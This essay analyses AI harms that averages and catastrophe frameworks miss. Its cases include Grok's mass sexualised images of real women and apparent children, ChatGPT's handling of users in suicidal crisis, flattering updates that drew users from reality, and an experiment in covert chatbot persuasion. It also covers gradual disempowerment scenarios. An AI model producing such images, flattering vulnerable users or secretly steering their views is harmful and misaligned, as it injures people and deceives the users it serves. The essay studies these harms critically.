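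There was an impact assessment, but it probably came too late. Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, a data protection assessment of how the office intervened in applications, acknowledges profiling and scoring and lists EU Charter rights that the process affected. It cites the European Data Protection Board, which was established in May 2018, so the ministry finished this version at least five years after the model went into use. The ministry had identified rights at stake, but the office still used the model until late 2019.

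The compensation is only a rough measure of the harm. About 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000, the guaranteed minimum, and parents can claim more for additional damage. According to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, another 286 parents did so between 1 April and 1 June 2026. But the total is well above the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The scandal would still fall outside that definition because the harm did not come from a single incident or a frontier model.

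DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports the data protection authority's penalty. The fine came more than eight years after the model went into use and amounts to less than 0.2% of the compensation.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. This happened over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

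The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH covered a slightly longer period and also counted images of men and children.

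CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This is about 0.5% of the total, so the estimate must be based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could put it outside that range. The harm would be very serious at either end of the range.

There is more doubt about consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. But Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts and did not determine consent. Some of the images may show adults who asked for them, or people who do not exist. Nobody appears to have counted the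 victims either. The images could show hundreds of thousands of women a few times each, or a much smaller group whom users targeted repeatedly.

The harm to each victim is hard to reverse because other people may have copied a picture before X removed it. Particle News reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had found were still publicly accessible on 15 January. Under the UN's severity test, these images would rate highly on gravity and irremediability even with only one victim.

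*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account on X admitting "lapses in safeguards". X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, although people could reportedly still use the separate Grok app to undress people in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) describes pressure from the British government on X to comply with UK law. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost a year later.

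The Commission is also investigating whether X assessed the risks before it launched the feature, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. xAI's risk framework, published in August 2025, concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Someone testing Grok's image editing for catastrophic capabilities could have passed it without ever asking it to undress a person. A small sample of the images users were generating would have revealed the problem, because at CCDH's rate about six or seven in every ten would have been sexualised.

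### ChatGPT users in suicidal crisis

Among chatbot users, severe harm is much rarer and harder to attribute. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

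By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed since October 2025, it would have amounted to about 1.35 million users a week. OpenAI does not seem to have updated the share. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data for its estimate of more than a million.

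Most of the people counted in these figures were probably already in danger before they opened ChatGPT. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. A chatbot may prevent deaths by sending some of these users to a helpline and cause deaths by encouraging others to harm themselves. An average across all 1.2 million could show no effect or a net benefit even if the chatbot contributed to the deaths of a few.

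OpenAI's estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 of a million users were in crisis, it would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

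In the same October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that its new model responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that undesired responses in real use fell by 65%. This is a substantial improvement, though OpenAI measured it against its own rules, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The remaining 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. But if only one in a thousand of those people received a harmful response, 1,200 people a week would be affected.

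Families began suing before these questions were settled. In early 2026 a court grouped many of the mental health cases into a single California proceeding. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December, including one from a father who alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Eight states filed another set of cases in October, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks.

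OpenAI replied to the states that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those of many competitors. It has asked the public to reserve judgement on the earlier cases until the facts emerge in court. That is reasonable for any one death, because a jury will have to consider everything else in the person's life. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how many people were harmed, since some claims may fail and other families may never learn what a relative discussed with a chatbot.

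OpenAI has added safeguards in several steps:

- **September 2025:** It began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also introduced parental controls.
- **May 2026:** It launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults. According to OpenAI's Japanese-language announcement (2026), the user names one person, whom OpenAI may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm.
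- **August 2026:** It introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* lists protections covering self-harm and eating disorders, break reminders, and alerts to parents in limited high-risk situations.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes findings that the alerts did not work as promised. Outside tests like these can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it fails for real teenagers. Trusted Contact requires a person to find the feature and set it up before a crisis, and NPR reports that finding it can be hard.

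Alerts also make a moral difference by identifying potential victims. Before a conversation, a user who may die is a statistical victim. Once a system has flagged the account and a reviewer has read the messages, OpenAI knows that a specific person is in immediate danger. If it then does nothing, that person's family has a much stronger complaint than if it had only set a detector's sensitivity slightly too low.

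### How a good average hides a failing group

Most evaluations report an average over all the test cases, and an average gives each group only as much influence as its share of the test:

Average accuracy = Σ (group's share of cases × accuracy for that group)

If ChatGPT failed every user in suicidal crisis and served everyone else perfectly, it would still succeed with 99.85% of its weekly users. A group that makes up 1% of cases can lower the overall success rate by at most one percentage point, however badly the system serves it.

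An average can improve while a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose an agency tests a fraud model on 10,000 applications, 500 of them from a minority, and then tests an update.

| | Applications | Errors before update | Errors after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 95 (1%) |
| Minority | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 340 (3.4%) | 295 (2.95%) |

Average accuracy rises from 96.6% to just over 97%, so an agency that looked only at the average would install the update. The simplest remedy is to publish a separate error rate for each group. A stricter one is to judge the system by its *worst-group score*, its accuracy for the group it serves worst. That score falls from 70% to 60%, so an agency that used it would reject the update.

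The type of error matters as well as the number. A fraud model can wrongly clear a family or wrongly accuse one, and accuracy counts both errors equally. An agency worried about ruining families should therefore report how often the model accuses innocent people in each group.

A small random sample may also contain no cases of a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens with frequency p, a reviewer needs to look at about 3/p examples. For the apparent images of children made with Grok, at 0.5%, that is about 600 images. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a reviewer would need about 6,000 messages to be fairly sure of finding one, and many more to find a bad reply. Developers therefore have to search for these conversations or write test cases that imitate them, as OpenAI now does.

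### From *Gender Shades* to current tests

The best-known study of error rates by group is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

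| | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised its gender classifier as almost 94% accurate, even though it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru's most important choice was to analyze gender and skin type together, because separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would have hidden part of the gap.

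Publishing these figures seems to have changed the products. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that companies fix this kind of gap faster when a published study names them, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

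In December 2025, the British government released tests that found the same problem in a facial recognition system police use to search for suspects. The National Physical Laboratory, which ran the tests, measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black people was an average of 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, so it matters far more than a wrong guess about gender.

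Reporting by group is less developed for chatbots. OpenAI's October 2025 results report psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance separately, which is an advance on a single safety score. They do not separate teenagers from adults or English from other languages. If a tenth of the test conversations about suicide involved teenagers, an overall score of 91% could mean 91% for everyone, or 95% for adults and 55% for teenagers. An outside organization tested ChatGPT for Teens in 2026, but after the product had launched.

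### Limits of the worst-group score

Judging a system by its worst group comes close to giving the worst-off absolute priority and has similar drawbacks. A developer could reject an update that helped a million people because it made results slightly worse for the lowest-scoring hundred. The conflict between worst-group and average performance may be smaller in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained image and language models to do well on their worst group. That group's accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed high. However, the researchers knew the groups in advance and could measure accuracy for each one.

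Small groups also give noisy results. If a model makes 3 mistakes on 30 people, its measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Picking out the worst of many groups makes this problem worse. Suppose a model has the same 10% error rate for everyone, and a developer tests it on 20 groups of 30 people. There is almost a four-in-five chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more by luck alone. Developers can reduce this problem by testing more people from small groups than their share of users would suggest, and by retesting a group that does badly before acting on the result. A small sample is a good reason to collect more data, but companies and agencies can also use it as an excuse not to investigate.

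Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. The Dutch office could have compared Dutch citizens with foreigners and still missed what happened to single parents on low incomes. OpenAI would learn nothing about people in suicidal crisis from a score by ethnicity or sex, because they share a situation rather than a demographic trait. In the Grok case, the victims were not the users, so a satisfaction survey of the people who requested the images could have given excellent results for every group, however the groups were chosen.

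### What the companies' other policies commit them to

AI companies can fairly reply that catastrophe frameworks were never meant to cover these harms. OpenAI has usage policies, safety teams and product tests for lesser harms, and its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes safety work at every stage from choosing training data to monitoring use after release. The company has put real effort into this work, but some of its commitments are much firmer than others.

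The firmest policies against severe harm to small groups concern child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* commits the company to banning any user who tries to generate or upload such material and reporting that user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI also bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem in their apps. Outsiders can understand what triggers the policy and what OpenAI must then do, and the reports go to a body outside the company.

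OpenAI's commitments on violence and suicide leave more to judgement than its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability in biology. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company trains ChatGPT to draw lines when a conversation moves towards threats or potential harm. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It set no pass mark, so if a new model scored 80% on the suicide tests where the last one scored 91%, OpenAI could release it without delay and without breaking this promise.

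Some reasons for the difference are defensible. The right reply to a person in distress depends on details that no rule can anticipate, and even clinicians disagree about it. A fixed pass mark might also tempt a company to train for the test. Still, OpenAI already scores its models on these conversations, so it could commit to investigating any significant drop in those scores before releasing a model, without claiming that a single score determines whether the model is safe.

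A team can also miss harm that nobody has asked it to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how updates in 2025 made ChatGPT friendlier and more flattering, and how some users spent weeks or months under its influence. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child abuse material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread the problem was. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If most alerts are false, as in the detector example, a small team will spend most of its time on people who are in no danger.

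Responsibility for preventing the harm differed in each case. At OpenAI, somebody was responsible for harm to users but began measuring an important part of it late, and the firmest duties still apply elsewhere. At X and xAI, the company that launched the feature could also have prevented the images, but it restricted the feature only after a public outcry. The Dutch benefits office bought nothing from a frontier developer, so no usage policy could have protected the families. The office was responsible for treating them fairly while it was stopping their benefits, and outsiders needed years to make it change.

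Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether OpenAI gives the share of people in crisis whom ChatGPT fails, with a separate figure for teenagers. Even if ChatGPT failed everyone in crisis, they would make up only 0.15% of all users.

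## Small harm to very many people

While an average can hide severe harm to a few people, slight harm to millions is hard to see because even the people who suffer it may not notice. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the harm exists before deciding whether to add it up across people.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*. A thousand torturers once had one victim each, and each torturer turned a dial a thousand times until the victim was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each victim's dial once. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

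If one turn causes a thousandth of a victim's agony, a torturer who gives one turn to each of 1,000 victims still causes as much pain as before, since 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. This is true only if an increase in pain that nobody can feel is a real harm. Parfit thought it was, because pain can become slightly less bad without the person noticing. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such acts, but finds Parfit's three main arguments about imperceptible effects highly questionable. Pain is something a person feels, so it is odd to call an unfelt increase more pain. But if each increase adds no pain, it is hard to explain how a thousand of them add up to agony.

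Parfit also held that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines this view. The view can explain, without relying on unfelt pain, why the torturers act wrongly. One problem, however, is that no victim will feel any better if one torturer stops while the other 999 carry on.

A third answer uses expected harm. If a victim notices only every fiftieth turn of the dial, a torturer who doesn't know where the dial stands has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a noticeable increase in pain. That increase is equal to 50 turns' worth of pain, so the expected harm of each turn is one turn's worth. This answer fails if no single turn is ever noticeable, which is how Parfit describes the case.

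Whichever answer is right, Parfit's example doesn't show that small losses to many people can add up to something as bad as one ruined family. Someone who denies that they can may still condemn the torturers, because each victim suffers terribly when the small contributions add up within one life. In Case A, the assistant's errors cost 150 million people $10 each, and the losses add up only across different lives. A company that causes all 150 million errors itself also can't claim that it added only a little harm. The example is most relevant when many companies each do a little damage to the same people, because none of them can then excuse itself by pointing out how little it added.

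### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Political persuasion by chatbots is a good test case because a company could slightly influence millions of users without telling them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed immediately, but they might have missed a subtler attempt.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler attempt at persuasion. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it normally for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.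 The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

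The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point shift was not significant on its own. The true shift could be zero, or more than three points.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Low exposure does not fully explain the result, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the chatbot's arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

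Users were somewhat aware of what was happening. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly. This seems right for brief instructions like theirs, but they acknowledge that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which they did not test.

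### One point in a large electorate

One percentage point could represent many votes, even though it sounds trivial. Suppose that 100 million people vote in a referendum, half of them use the same chatbot, and the company that runs it wants a "yes". Only people who would otherwise vote "no" can change sides, and they make up half the voters.

Votes moved = voters × share using the chatbot × share opposed × shift

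100,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 250,000

Each of these votes moves from one side to the other, so the gap changes by 500,000 votes, or half a percentage point. That would reverse the result only if it was very close. If the "yes" side was equally likely to finish anywhere from 10 points behind to 10 points ahead, the chance of reversing the result would be 0.5/20, or 1 in 40.

This calculation needs several generous assumptions. Even if they hold, the confidence interval runs from 400,000 votes lost to 925,000 gained. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and ordinary users may give a chatbot fewer chances to persuade them. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until polling day, that no rival chatbot pushes the other way, and that no journalist exposes the scheme. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views about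 it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they also say that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

Open persuasion is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and canvassers by about 7p.

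The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

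Laboratory results like these measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates this "accept" step from the earlier "receive" step, in which the message reaches the voter. Based on the figures from the basic income experiment, an open conversation with one user in twenty would move about as many votes as eight weeks of covert argument with every user. Reaching even one in twenty may be hard. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, though the share of people who discuss an election at least once is probably higher.

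### Manipulation in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before release. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. An unnamed safety researcher defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is vaguer than a weapons risk and hard to test before release.

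OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, when it listed it among the systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The entry covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

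The basic income experiment partly supports OpenAI, since a test before release would probably have measured something like the 21-point effect and missed how rarely the subject came up. But monitoring users cannot protect them from a company that gives the covert instruction itself. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for political changes in its answers. Eight weeks of slight influence would also probably not meet the framework's single-incident condition.

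Google created a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) applies it to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, causing severe additional expected harm. The change can happen over many interactions, so this definition covers slow influence better than a single-incident rule does. But "substantially" probably excludes a tiny shift in each of a hundred million people, even if those shifts together decided an election.

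### Harm to something people share

If covert persuasion did reverse a referendum, it would be hard to describe the damage as a sum of losses to individuals. Most people would have voted the same way anyway, and those who changed their minds might be content. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, would call this *societal harm*, meaning harm to an interest that society as a whole shares, as distinct from *collective harm*, the sum of the harms to members of a group. A biased facial recognition system causes collective harm to the people it misidentifies. It also causes societal harm, because even people it never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

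Smuha explains why individual lawsuits are unlikely to prevent such harm. People may not know that a system affected them, or may find the harm too small to be worth the cost of a legal challenge. They may also have consented to the practice in exchange for a convenient service, even though it also affects others. The harm often appears late and comes from many organisations, so it is hard to prove who caused it.

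Adding societal harm on top of every other harm might count the same damage twice, as when an assessor counts a stolen election once for each voter and again for "democracy". A sceptic can reasonably object to this on the grounds that anything bad for society must be bad for some of the people in it. The objection is weaker against using the category at all. The 250,000 votes have almost no effect until they reverse the result, and then they affect everyone, so a fixed loss per vote would misrepresent the harm.

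Measurement is the more serious difficulty. Smuha concedes that abstract interests such as the rule of law are harder to measure than an oil spill, and proposes dividing them into more concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do. This would help a regulator notice a decline, but it would not necessarily show that AI caused it.

EU law has since come to treat some harms of this kind as systemic risks. But *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules still miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems because they focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals.

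### Small disruptions that could lead to a collapse

Small harms could also end in catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

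The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have damaged trust and weakened the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets collapse, distrustful populations and governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This makes a global crisis more believable, but the world's recovery is also evidence of resilience. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor them and look for early warnings, which is sensible advice but doesn't show that the catastrophe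 is more likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the stronger criticism that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also react to harm, as when people protest, change the law or stop using a product. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but the scenario still gets worse overall.

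This dispute matters because a small difference in the rate of repair can determine whether a society collapses. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses at 40. If AI disruptions remove 5 points a year and repairs restore 4, it collapses after 60 years. If repairs restore 5, it never collapses. The number of disruptions is the same in both cases, so an assessor who only counted harms could not tell which society was in danger.

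### Losses of influence that look like gains

Expected-harm assessment has particular trouble with changes that benefit people at every step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to give people what they want.

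People could lose influence over companies and governments even if no AI seizes power. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A government might protect people's incomes by taxing AI companies and supporting everyone else, but citizens would then depend on a state that had less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and, in the worst case, could leave people unable to secure food and shelter.

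Many people might not notice their influence declining because they could be getting richer. Each step might bring cheaper goods, faster public services or less crime, so an assessor who recorded only losses would find almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly, using measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. These are useful measures of dependence on AI, but greater dependence wouldn't by itself show that anything had gone wrong.

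*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the assistants distort their users' values but the teams still outperform people working alone, more and more important work could drift away from what humans want.

Critics dispute both how harmful gradual disempowerment would be and how hard it would be to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so giving decisions to an AI that shares human values could be a very good outcome. It also asks why people could not deal with problems as they emerge. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without much opposition.

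People might also use AI to defend themselves, with each person having an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that this would help only a little, because companies and states also pursue goals of their own. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the theory gives the example of an arms race, in which cleverer diplomats on every side might still fail to reach an agreement. The defender is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Much of the disagreement depends on that question, and there is little evidence on it yet.

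### Counting harm that nobody reports

Incident databases record single events, so they are poorly suited to all of these harms. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, the lowest severity level, "Negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a million reports of slight harm could produce the same count as a million reports of none.

People might never report covert persuasion, because nobody can tell from their own experience that a chatbot made them slightly more likely to change their mind. Researchers therefore have to compare large groups. Even the 2,566 people who completed the final survey in the basic income experiment were too few to measure a 1-point shift reliably. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

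Regulators of air pollution deal with much the same problem, and they do add up small effects. Suppose that a power station adds 0.1 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic metre of air that 20 million people breathe. Normally 1% of them, or 200,000, die each year. If each extra microgram raises the death rate by 0.8%, the pollution causes:

200,000 × 0.1 × 0.008 = 160 deaths a year

Each person's added risk is only 8 in a million, and no doctor could identify the 160 people killed each year. At $10 million per death, the harm still comes to $1.6 billion a year, so a filter that prevented it for $500 million would be well worth the cost. The numbers are invented, but regulators use this kind of calculation to set limits without waiting for proof that a particular chimney killed a particular person.

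The total harm from pollution is close to the $1.5 billion of losses in Case A, but pollution exposes millions of people to a small risk and some of them die, while nobody loses more than $10 because of the assistant. A person can therefore consistently add up the harm from pollution while refusing to add up the losses from wrong fares. Pollution is a better model for slight increases in the risk of suicide or violence than for minor inconvenience.

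AI regulators also lack a reliable measure of exposure and a known relationship between exposure and harm, both of which the calculation needs. For pollution, air monitors measure exposure. For AI, Smuha proposes a body similar to the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information about the environment. In the basic income experiment, the third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but showed no sign of being more persuaded. Although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small difference, it is a reason not to assume that twice as much exposure does twice as much harm.

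The rights that environmental law gives the public would be easier to copy. Smuha notes that members of the public can request environmental information, comment on proposed projects and challenge unlawful decisions without first proving that they suffered harm. Similar rights for AI would let people act on harms too small for any one person to sue over, but would also make it easier to delay useful projects.

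### When adding up goes too far

Critics of aggregation worry that adding up small harms could justify almost anything. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) considers the extreme case of killing someone to stop them from inflicting a tiny harm on each of a great many people, and suggests that this could sometimes be permissible. If so, preventing enough small harms can also justify less drastic measures, such as banning a chatbot.

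Restrictions also cause small losses, which belong in the same sum as the harms they prevent. Suppose that a regulator required the assistant in Case A to show warnings that halved its errors but took each user two minutes a month to read. If half an hour is worth $10, the warnings would cost each user $8 a year and save them $5. Across 150 million users, the rule would cost $1.2 billion a year to prevent $750 million of harm, but a regulator who counted only the harm would approve it.

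Measurement errors are harder to deal with, because multiplying by 150 million magnifies them too. If a survey estimated the average loss in Case A at $10, with a margin of error of $12, the total could be anything from a gain of $300 million to a loss of $3.3 billion. A regulator who relied only on central estimates could find a billion-dollar harm in almost any popular product. It seems reasonable to require better evidence for each person's loss as the number of people grows.

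Many small harms can also add up to a total that outranks graver harms, as when the assistant's errors outrank the ruin of 2,000 families. Limited aggregation prevents this, but it might also disregard the stolen referendum, since no single voter has a claim nearly as strong as that of a family that has lost its home. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to treat the fairness of an election as a shared interest, as Smuha does, rather than as millions of separate claims.

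Covert persuasion is more objectionable for its deception than for the size of its effect. Velez and colleagues compare its effect to that of campaign advertisements, which are legal in most democracies, so a ban based on the number of votes moved would have to cover those too. But viewers generally know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, whereas a chatbot that secretly argues against its users' views deceives them even if none of them changes their mind.
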